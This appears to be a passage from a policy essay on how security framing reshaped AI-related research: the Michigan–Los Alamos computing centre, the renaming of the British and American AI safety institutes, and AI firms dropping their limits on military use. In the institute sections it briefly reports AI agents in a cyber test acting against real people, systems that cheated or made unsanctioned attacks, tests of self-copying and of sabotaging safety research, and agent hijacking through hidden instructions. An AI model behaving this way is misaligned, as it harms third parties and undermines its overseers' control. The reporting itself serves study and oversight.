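Wagner's draft paper, which found that China's international co-authorship held up best in the fields closest to military use, is the broadest attempt to find the effect of these rules in published research. Between 2018 and 2022 the share of Chinese scientists' papers with foreign co-authors fell by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 points in psychology. (The draft is inconsistent about how many subjects and which years it covers.)

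There is little sign of a retreat in the number of international papers. By Wagner's figures, Chinese scientists published about 140,000 papers with foreign co-authors in 2018 and about 230,000 in 2025. That is an increase of more than 60 per cent, although she describes the growth as very slow.

Her comparison has two weaknesses as a test of American rules. It counts foreign co-authors from every country, so the result would not change if a Chinese engineer replaced an American partner with a German one, even though the American rule would have had its intended effect. It also depends on the government having put little pressure on the health fields. The National Institutes of Health began investigating undisclosed Chinese ties in 2018, and more than 100 scientists lost their jobs, so medical researchers may have had as much reason to be nervous as engineers.

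In *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science*, Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues made a narrower and more convincing comparison, between American life scientists who had worked with partners in China and similar scientists whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After the investigations began, the output of scientists with partners in China fell relative to that of the other group, especially when measured by citations.

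Surveys can also reveal collaborations that never started. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them. Xie and colleagues also found that departures by scientists of Chinese descent increased after 2018, and that a growing share of those who left went to China.

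People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and many who think about emigrating never go. The pandemic and China's improving laboratories must also explain some of the departures. But the answers about federal grants are hard to dismiss. If they are even roughly right, rules meant to protect federally funded research led many experienced scientists to stop applying for federal grants. AI research would be especially vulnerable because so many of its researchers in the United States were born in China.

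### Michigan and Los Alamos

In December 2024 the University of Michigan announced that it would build a large computing centre with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory, part of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, designed the first atomic bombs and still designs and certifies American warheads. According to the university's *U-M, Los Alamos to develop AI research facility in Michigan* (2024), half of the centre would serve the laboratory's research on "critical national security AI challenges" and the other half would be for academic work.

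Los Alamos wanted the building more than any particular research. Its site in New Mexico is running short of the space and water that large computers require. Michigan's administrators seem to have been eager to help, much as Frederick Terman had been at Stanford. The university would have lost little of its present income by refusing. Los Alamos manages $40 million in research contracts with Michigan, whose research spending from all sources was $2.16 billion in fiscal 2025.

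The University of Michigan gives the cost of the centre as $1.25 billion, with the money coming from four sources:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos, directly | $300 million |
| The university, directly | $220 million |
| Financing that the university will arrange | $630 million |
| The state of Michigan | $100 million |

Los Alamos would get 240,000 square feet, where it could do classified research, and the university about 50,000 for work it can publish. The laboratory would use about 90 per cent of the computing power and the university 10 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *U-M Regents approve "research computing center" in Ypsilanti Township* (2026).

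Rohde, a historian at Michigan's school of public policy, adds the university's two contributions and concludes that its $850 million of support for Los Alamos will dwarf its investment in all its other research, which was $699 million in fiscal 2025. This comparison is too harsh because it sets the cost of a building that will last for decades against one year's research budget. Los Alamos will also be a tenant (Nissen, 2026, *U-M approves $1.25B supercomputing research center despite community pushback*). If its rent repays the borrowed money, the university's own contribution is closer to $220 million.

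Her historical comparison is stronger. In 1946 the university paid the government $1 for a former bomber factory at Willow Run, about 15 miles from its campus, and used it for military research, most of it secret. By the late 1950s a faculty committee could not "agree on any basic justification" for the university's involvement, but thought the money was too good to give up. Willow Run researchers later developed sensors that US forces used to detect guerrillas in Vietnam. In 1968 the university barred contracts whose specific purpose was to kill or incapacitate people, and strictly limited secret research. In 1972 it gave up the laboratories, which became an independent non-profit institute and kept working for the military, as Draper's laboratory did after leaving MIT.

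University of Michigan officials with security clearances reviewed the contracts at Willow Run. Officials admit that the university will most likely not know what Los Alamos is doing in the new centre. The university's norms have therefore changed considerably since 1968, even if no Michigan scientist has yet changed a research question.

Rohde also expects the research questions to change. Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, has described a "loop" in which weapons funding supports basic science and civilian results spin "into nuclear weapons". His description is good evidence of the laboratory's hopes. But Michigan scientists already work with Los Alamos on subjects such as the behaviour of hot plasma, and the two institutions have published nearly 2,000 papers together, so the centre may strengthen an existing tendency more than it creates a new one.

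The university's president, Domenico Grasso, argues that it needs the computers to remain a leading research institution, and has compared its current machines to rotary-dial telephones. The university points to civilian uses, including an AI tool that helps surgeons find remaining tumour tissue during brain operations. It says Los Alamos will use simulation to keep existing warheads safe and reliable without live tests, and that nobody will make weapons or handle nuclear materials at the computing facility. It adds that Los Alamos does other security work, such as protecting the power grid from cyber attacks. Laboratory officials have confirmed, however, that their part of the facility will be used mainly for research on the nuclear stockpile.

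Local opponents have talked about the site at least as much as about the weapons. In August 2025 Ypsilanti Township passed a resolution against building on Textile Road, beside the Huron River, citing the environment, health, safety and noise. Its attorney, Doug Winters, warned that the centre would put a "bullseye target" on the township (Michigan Public, *U of M purchases 124 acres in Ypsilanti Township as potential site*, 2026). Township officials at first preferred the old industrial site at Willow Run, but the university rejected it, citing contamination and property problems. By August 2026 Winters said they did not want the centre anywhere in the township. They had little power to stop it, because Michigan's constitution gives public universities enough autonomy to ignore local zoning laws (Michigan Public, *University of Michigan chooses site for controversial "computing center" near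 Ypsilanti*, 2026).

On 19 November 2026 the university's governing board approved the project by seven votes to one. The dissenter, Paul Brown, wanted the university to find "a community that will consent", according to WEMU's *U-M Board of Regents votes to proceed with Ypsi Township research computing* (2026). He did not object to nuclear research in explaining his vote. The board authorised officials to seek bids and sign construction contracts, with a first phase of about $450 million. Grasso promised $5 million for community projects in the township.

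The university now expects the centre to open in autumn 2031, about a year later than planned. Winters says the township has authorised him to use "all legal means" to prevent construction. Township officials also hope that the governor-elect, Jocelyn Benson, will carry out her proposal for a one-year moratorium on new data centres. The university insists it is building a research facility, not a data centre, so it may well argue that a moratorium would not apply.

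## The British and American AI safety institutes

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a government office that would test the most advanced AI systems for dangers. By June 2025 both governments had dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Both offices kept publishing under their new names, so readers can check whether the research changed along with the framing.

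The institutes were less able to resist than a university is, because their researchers were government employees and ministers could rewrite the mission or close the office. A researcher who disagreed could do little except resign.

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which means preventing harm in general, including harm from faulty machines, from security, which usually implies an attacker. If the change of word affects research, a security institute would be expected to do more work on hackers and terrorists and less on harms that need no attacker, such as chatbots that discriminate or AI systems that escape their operators' control.

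### What the institutes set out to do

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British office four subjects for its first evaluations:

- misuse, including cyber crime, biological and chemical weapons, and disinformation campaigns;
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy;
- weaknesses in the safeguards and security of AI systems;
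- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

The paper stated that both safety and security were "in scope". It also stated that the institute would not be a regulator and would not declare any AI system safe.

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. It tested models and signed agreements with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. It also worked with outside scientists, whose original research agreement encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs, according to *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025).

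### Britain drops bias

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose first subjects included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the national security community.

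Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name better matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which made bias and discrimination part of one of its four priorities. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. But he also warned that some risks might come "from the models themselves" rather than from people misusing them, which suggests that he did not want to restrict the institute to human attackers.

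The announcement came days after an international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President J. D. Vance called for less regulation. Fortune (2025) reports that neither Britain nor the United States signed the summit's declaration on responsible AI. The British government may have wanted to please the new US administration, though ministers did not give that as a reason.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" about the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The objections seem to have had no effect. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, omits bias from its six areas of risk, which are cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could also help someone make a weapon), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human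 influence and societal resilience. Most of the rest of the 2023 programme remains under different headings.

### The American changes

The American institute came under pressure before it was renamed. In February 2025, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of recently hired federal staff. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was so new. Vance had just told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". NIST staff expected the agency to lose 497 jobs, according to *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, an Effective Altruism Forum post.

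By March, NIST had sent the institute's outside partners new instructions. Smith reports that it removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Scientists who had signed up to look for discrimination were now asked to look for ideological bias. In July, President Trump made this new meaning of "bias" official by barring federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias, which his order defined to include diversity, equity and inclusion, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

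In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. Yet the tasks he gave CAISI in the same statement were mostly about national security and competition with other countries.

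CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement did not mention loss of control or discrimination. CAISI was to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in the AI systems of America's adversaries. Unusually for a testing laboratory, it would also oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure that the United States dominated international standards.

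*Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes the change as a shift from public accountability and long-term risk to speed and global competitiveness. Lutnick's list of tasks supports this description but, like Kyle's promise that nothing would change, it is only a stated agenda.

### What the British institute published

The British institute's blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, lets readers compare what ministers announced with what the researchers did. It carried 25 posts from early February 2024 until the institute was renamed, and 72 between then and 26 October 2026. The table sorts the posts by main subject, based on their titles and summaries.

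| Main subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack and defence | 1 | 9 |
| Biology and chemistry | 0 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 18 |
| Persuasion and other influence on people | 1 | 4 |
| Bias and discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| Crime, safeguards and other misuse | 1 | 9 |
| Work, resilience and other social effects | 1 | 4 |
| Testing methods, partnerships and general news | 19 | 26 |
| **Total** | **25** | **72** |

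Cyber research grew, as the new name suggests. But the institute published twice as many posts on loss of control as on cyber, though loss of control is a risk that doesn't require a human attacker. For example, it built a test of whether AI systems can copy themselves without help, and studied whether they would sabotage safety research. Loss of control was the subject of 2 of the 6 posts about a particular risk before the renaming (33 per cent) and 18 of the 46 afterwards (39 per cent).

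The institute's grants show a similar pattern. In October 2024 it offered researchers up to £200,000 each to study how society could cope with AI, and it announced the 20 winners in April 2025, after the renaming. The first fund it created under its new name had the same limit. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the fund supported research on protecting critical industries and preventing misuse, but also on human oversight and control of AI systems.

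In February 2026 the institute announced funding for 60 projects in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Total funding for the programme had reached £27 million, some from outside partners. The 20 earlier grants could have cost at most £4 million. The institute was therefore still interested in more than hackers and terrorists.

The institute also kept studying persuasion. In September 2025 it reported on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and in December it published a large study in *Science* on what makes AI persuasive. In June 2026 it released a related test of whether AI systems disclose their identity when users ask. A security institute can easily justify this research because a hostile government could use AI to persuade or deceive people. The institute's 2026 work on sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users)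 and its pilot study of how much AI raises productivity at work are harder to justify on security grounds.

The count has several weaknesses:

- Six posts about particular risks are too few to give a reliable picture of the earlier agenda.
- A test for bias could be inside a post about general methods, and the count would miss it.
- Some posts belong in two categories. Four of the posts on loss of control concern AI systems that cheated or made unsanctioned attacks, mostly in cyber tests. If they counted as cyber research, the totals would be 13 for cyber and 14 for loss of control.
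- Blog posts are not a measure of staff time or money.
- The institute does not publish all its work. Its research agenda withholds the details of its dual-use science, so the two posts on biology reveal almost nothing about how much it does.

It is also uncertain how much of this research the institute would have done without the security framing. Several of the 2026 posts on loss of control followed unplanned events, including one in which AI agents in a routine cyber test acted against real people and organisations. Any institute would have investigated that, whatever its name. The figures are therefore good evidence that the security framing did not stop research on loss of control, but they reveal little about whether it encouraged that research.

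Bias is the only subject that ministers named and dropped, but the institute had not devoted a post to it even before the renaming. Kyle was wrong about the institute's founding remit but closer to the truth about its published work. He may have cancelled more future research than current research, which would not show up in a count like this one.

### What the American centre tested

The American evidence is thinner. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The three best-documented evaluations since the renaming were all of Chinese models:

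| Model | Date | What the evaluation covered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (three models) | 2025 | Performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Capability compared with other Chinese models |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber capability, jointly with the British institute |

None of the three was mainly about loss of control or discrimination. They closely fit Lutnick's instructions to assess "adversary AI systems" and "the state of international AI competition."

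CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* notes that CAISI also found the Chinese models repeating inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives. The centre was therefore still testing for a kind of political bias, but it treated that bias as a form of foreign influence.

Some technical work continued with little change. Before the renaming, the institute had studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or website so that an AI agent reading it does something harmful. About a year later, NIST still called this a key area for CAISI, and the centre had also put this work to competitive use by comparing DeepSeek's models with American ones.

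Five evaluations are too few to establish a trend, and CAISI may have tested American models without publishing the results. CAISI also has some reason to evaluate Chinese models after their release, because their developers are unlikely to share them beforehand. Still, the published American work moved further towards its government's new priorities than the British work did.

### Did security language lower the standard?

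Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they object to how much risk governments accept when they use AI for defence, which a count of topics cannot measure.

Khlaaf and Myers West begin their argument with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped develop methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought experts should measure a risk but society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, a number engineers can test a design against. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that no democratic body has set such a threshold for AI, and they argue that AI companies and safety organisations have used talk of an arms race with China to set their own.

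Khlaaf and Myers West call the next step "safety revisionism". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific place. AI developers have borrowed the term for much looser claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". Developers also test a model's general capabilities, which cannot show whether it is reliable enough for a particular job, such as choosing military targets. Khlaaf and Myers West name the British institute among the bodies that take this approach. If officials mistake such tests for proper safety engineering, they may approve dangerous systems in the name of national security.

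This is a strong criticism of capability testing, but the dates do not support blaming the institute's new name. The British institute was planning capability tests in November 2023 and began writing about safety cases in August 2024, six months before it became a security institute. It had also said from the start that its tests would not certify any system as safe, and its founding paper set no stricter standard that the change to security language could have lowered.

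The institute has not abandoned traditional safety engineering either. According to its 2025 research agenda, it maps the risks of autonomous systems with fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Khlaaf and Myers West list this among the established methods that AI developers are replacing. But using it to look for risks does not prove a system safe for military use, so their main complaint stands.

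The argument could still be right about defence ministries, which buy AI systems and decide how much testing to require, but the institutes' publications are the wrong place to look for evidence of that.

### Did it protect the research?

The opposite view is that the new language let the institutes keep doing technical safety research under governments that disliked the word "safety". MacKenzie described the American change as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

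The argument is most plausible for the United States, where the institute's staff were expecting to lose their jobs in February 2025. In July 2026 their successors were publishing cyber evaluations. Lutnick might have kept the office even under its old name, but calling its work a matter of security and competition gave the administration a reason to keep an office it had seemed ready to cut.

The American institute, CAISI, also lost more than its British counterpart. It kept its work on hacking and hijacking, but its partners' instructions no longer include "AI fairness", and its list of tasks omits loss of control. The new language may have protected only the research that officials already considered useful for security.

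The British institute needed this protection less, since there is no sign that ministers planned to close it. Almost all of its technical research survived, and the record fits MacKenzie's reading, that the institute was renamed, better than the claim that it had abandoned safety. Its acceptance of the new name and the removal of bias from its remit counts as acquiescence on Oliver's scale. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security "from the start". He could have said this to describe the work accurately or to protect it.

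American legislators may make the security label permanent. A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST.

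## AI companies and their limits on military work

The AI safety institutes had to accept whatever mission their ministers gave them, but the companies whose models they test had more choice. Several of these companies had policies against some kinds of military work. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each dropped or loosened those policies, although no government had publicly told them to.

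### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to get software that could pick out objects such as vehicles in drone video, because it was recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied some of the software under a contract reportedly worth about $9 million. When employees found out, more than 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Kelleher (2018) writes in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens resigned the following month, though the news site Gizmodo, which first reported the resignations, counted about a dozen.

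Google confirmed that it would let the contract expire in 2019. Days later, in June 2018, it published its AI principles (CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*). Google promised not to "design or deploy" weapons, or any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

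These promises were narrower than a ban on military work. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The principles might not have excluded Maven, since it is debatable whether software that labels drone footage "directly" facilitates injury.

Google's AI principles seem to have lost it some business. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications. The Pentagon lost little from Google's limits, because Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the Project Maven work. In December 2022, with the principles still in force, Google became one of four companies sharing a replacement cloud contract worth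 up to $9 billion.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its whole list of AI applications it would not pursue. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) confirmed the removal from screenshots in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. Two executives wrote in *Responsible AI*, Google's blog post announcing the revision, that the company would stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and check that benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". The old list had included both tests, along with specific promises about weapons and surveillance that the revision dropped.

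### OpenAI and Meta change their rules

OpenAI's usage policies for customers used to ban "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January 2024 the company deleted "military and warfare" and told customers not to "develop or use weapons". It did not announce the change, and most people learned of it from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the edit only as making the rules clearer and more specific to each service.

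A spokesperson told Army Technology that OpenAI was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old ban might not have allowed this. That was a good reason to amend the rule, but an exception for defensive cyber work would have been enough. Lucy Suchman, who had criticised DARPA's AI programme in the 1980s, told The Intercept that the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons "narrowly defined". In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones.

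OpenAI's policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 again bans weapons development and use, and bans national-security uses "without our review and approval", but OpenAI can grant exceptions to partners it chooses. The rule has changed from a prohibition to a licensing system run by OpenAI, so outsiders can no longer learn from the public policy how the armed forces may use the company's technology.

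Meta used a similar method. Its terms for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download, barred use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024 Meta kept this wording but announced that US national-security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use the models. It soon extended the exception to close American allies. Three days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes, apparently without permission. The ban had therefore restricted the American military, which obeys licences, more effectively than it restricted the Chinese military.

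### The Pentagon's contracts

In June 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". In July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. It mainly wanted AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) for combat, intelligence and office work.

The contracts are worth up to $800 million in total, but the companies may receive less. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award.

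OpenAI had sought this business. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Katrina Mulligan, its head of federal partnerships and a veteran of the defence and intelligence agencies, was preparing projects with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories and the defence industry. That same month the Army Reserve commissioned several technology executives as lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer. This looks like self-mobilisation, though for OpenAI both patriotism and the search for customers favoured military work.

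In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. It said the models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions.

*OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports that the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system for lawful purposes but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit on weapons therefore depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy. OpenAI's practical safeguards may matter more. It runs the models on its own cloud rather than installing them on military devices, keeps its safety software in place, and has engineers with security clearances working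 alongside the users.

### What the companies asked Washington for

In early 2025 the White House invited proposals for a national strategy called the AI Action Plan. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes four submissions from AI companies and finds security arguments in all of them.

| Company | Security argument | Request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | China's Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government, and relief from a "patchwork" of state rules |
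| Google | America is in a "global AI competition" that policy will decide | Federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | China is building powerful AI with military uses, and authoritarian governments are courting American companies | More energy, fewer barriers to deploying AI, and federal capacity to test powerful models |
| Amazon | National security benefits from "technological dynamism and open markets" | Policies that encourage both |

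Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win a technological race. He thinks the country would give up lasting protections for very little, because its lead would be brief. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months.

His selected quotations show that the companies used the same argument, but they make the companies' goals look more alike than they were. Anthropic's proposal for federal testing would have increased oversight. The barriers it wanted removed seem to have been mostly those that slow federal agencies' own adoption of AI, so the company was asking for customers more than for deregulation. OpenAI made the clearest commercial use of the security argument when it told the White House that America would effectively lose the race if copyright law stopped American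 companies from training on protected works.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned of losing to China. The Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1. Few senators doubted that China was a serious rival, so in the Copenhagen School's terms, the Senate was an audience that accepted the threat but rejected the exceptional measure.

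On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the reported terms do not restrict military use. Trump promised to name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported. The appointment put a security official in charge of overseeing a largely civilian industry.

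The accord resembles what OpenAI had requested 18 months earlier, but by then the company was asking for more than voluntary measures. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that in October OpenAI supported requiring shutdown controls and annual independent audits in California.

### Who was shaping whom

The submissions raise the possibility that companies shape the security framing as much as it shapes them. Companies were early to use this framing. In April 2018, while Google's employees were protesting against Maven, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing described American technology companies as a "key asset" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave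 threats" to national security within two to three years.

AI companies did not invent the national-security framing. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, and in October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to slow China's military modernisation.

The fate of those export rules is better evidence of industry's influence. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that the government measured danger by computing power because chips are easy to count and inspect, without defining the military uses it wanted to prevent. This made the rules easy to bargain over. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a broad framework for exporting chips and models. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and harm to diplomacy. In December the government allowed Nvidia to sell powerful chips to approved Chinese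 customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie infer the companies' influence from official explanations and do not trace any lobbying, but the sequence suggests that a security rule was easier to drop once it cost American companies sales.

For the limits on military work, the dates help to separate three explanations: existing business, hoped-for sales and political pressure.

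| Change | Defence business at the time | Political setting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Already working with DARPA | Biden administration, with no known threat |
| Meta, November 2024 | Llama was free, so no direct sales | Three days after the report on Chinese military use, and the day before the presidential election |
| Google, February 2025 | Pentagon cloud supplier since 2022 | Fifteen days after Trump's inauguration |

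Political pressure explains Google's change better than OpenAI's or Meta's. Fortune (2025) points out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended Trump's inauguration. OpenAI made its change a year before Trump took office, so pressure from him cannot explain it. It is also a doubtful explanation of Meta's change, which came before anyone knew who would win the election. Meta faced a different political problem, because critics wanted to restrict freely downloadable models on the grounds that they helped China. Supplying American agencies let Meta present its models as a national asset.

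The prospect of sales better explains the three rule changes. All three came before the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, and Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* pointed out within days that OpenAI's new wording could open up the defence market. At OpenAI and Google, the military work had begun before the rules changed. The companies do not seem to have rewritten their principles first and then looked for suitable customers.

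None of the companies faced a known penalty for keeping its rules. The government first publicly imposed a heavy penalty in February 2026, a year after the last of the three changes, when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials may have applied pressure in private, but the public record suggests that the companies largely wanted to make these changes.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' answers

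Google justified its revision by writing that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people and defend infrastructure. A related argument is that rivals will do military work anyway, so a company that refuses gives up its influence without preventing the work. Palantir's takeover of Maven supports this argument, but only for one contract.

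The democratic argument is harder to assess because it is unclear which uses it covers. The United States was already a democracy in 2018, when Google thought it could help the armed forces without building weapons. Google's better argument is that the technology has changed. A company that sells one general-purpose model to millions of customers cannot easily judge each use by its "principal purpose". But the 2018 principles already distinguished general-purpose tools from custom work, so Google could have kept its promise for custom work.

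Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that OpenAI's 2024 wording replaced a safety standard with a legal one. She pointed out that developing weapons is often lawful, but language models generate false information, and in war such errors could kill civilians. The companies answer that accountable governments should decide what is acceptable. OpenAI wrote in its national-security principles that neither unaccountable regimes nor a small group should make that decision. That argument is a good reason for a company not to overrule a legislature but a weaker reason to sell to the military, because a firm that declines a contract leaves voters and legislators as free as before.

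The argument also assumes that democratic institutions can see what is happening. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had published only snippets of its Pentagon contract, so the public had to trust both the company and the government. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, supported the revised contract but agreed that people should not have to rely on trust in AI laboratories or intelligence agencies. In August, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* that it would offer oversight bodies tools, training and expertise. These bodies may need the help, but it would come from a supplier whose products they are supposed to scrutinise.

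### Employee protest in 2018 and since

The 4,000 employees who signed against Project Maven made up slightly under 5 per cent of the workforce of Google's parent company. Their protest helped to end the contract and produce a written policy. In February 2019, more than 100 Microsoft employees asked their company to cancel a $479 million contract for Army headsets, but its chief executive refused.

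Employees have won fewer concessions since 2024. In April of that year, Google workers held sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and the company fired about 50 people. In May, nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts. Time reported that the signatories were about 5 per cent of the laboratory's staff, close to the proportion of employees across Google who had opposed Maven. By August they had received no meaningful response.

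DeepMind employees argued in a letter that military work conflicted with Google's AI principles. Nine months later, Google deleted the passage that best supported their argument. Employees can point to a written limit when they challenge managers, so removing it can weaken later protests even if it does not change any contract.

Critics of OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Department of War had a partial success. Employees questioned the deal in public, and some customers moved to Anthropic's Claude, which reached the top of Apple's App Store. OpenAI announced the deal on a Friday and by the following Monday had added a ban on intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought from commercial suppliers. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.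 The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* attributes the speed of the change largely to leaks about how the company had pursued the deal.

The protest changed the terms but not the decision to work with the military. Paying customers also helped, so the protest is weaker evidence than the Maven campaign of what employees can achieve by themselves.

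### Have the research programmes changed?

A usage policy governs customers and does not necessarily affect what a company's scientists study. Google's 2018 principles also covered what the company itself would "design", so removing them could change its research, but little change is visible so far. In the post that announced the revision, Google also reported more than 300 papers on responsibility and safety, and extended its safety framework to cover AI systems that deliberately undermine human control.

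OpenAI has taken on some security research, including the DARPA project and, by its own account, a bioscience partnership with Los Alamos. Its safety and alignment researchers also help oversee the Pentagon deployment, which presumably takes them away from other work. However, the company would be interested in cyber defence and biological risk even without a military customer, so these projects are weak evidence that the Pentagon has changed OpenAI's research agenda.

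In June 2025 Anthropic introduced versions of Claude for national-security customers and said they refused less often when handling classified material. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Military Will Not Use Tech for Surveillance or Weaponry* (2026), OpenAI has accused other AI companies of having "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for such customers and said it would not supply models without safety training. Udinmwen (2026), in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, later reported on documents suggesting that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely refuse a request. This is not evidence that OpenAI supplied such a model.

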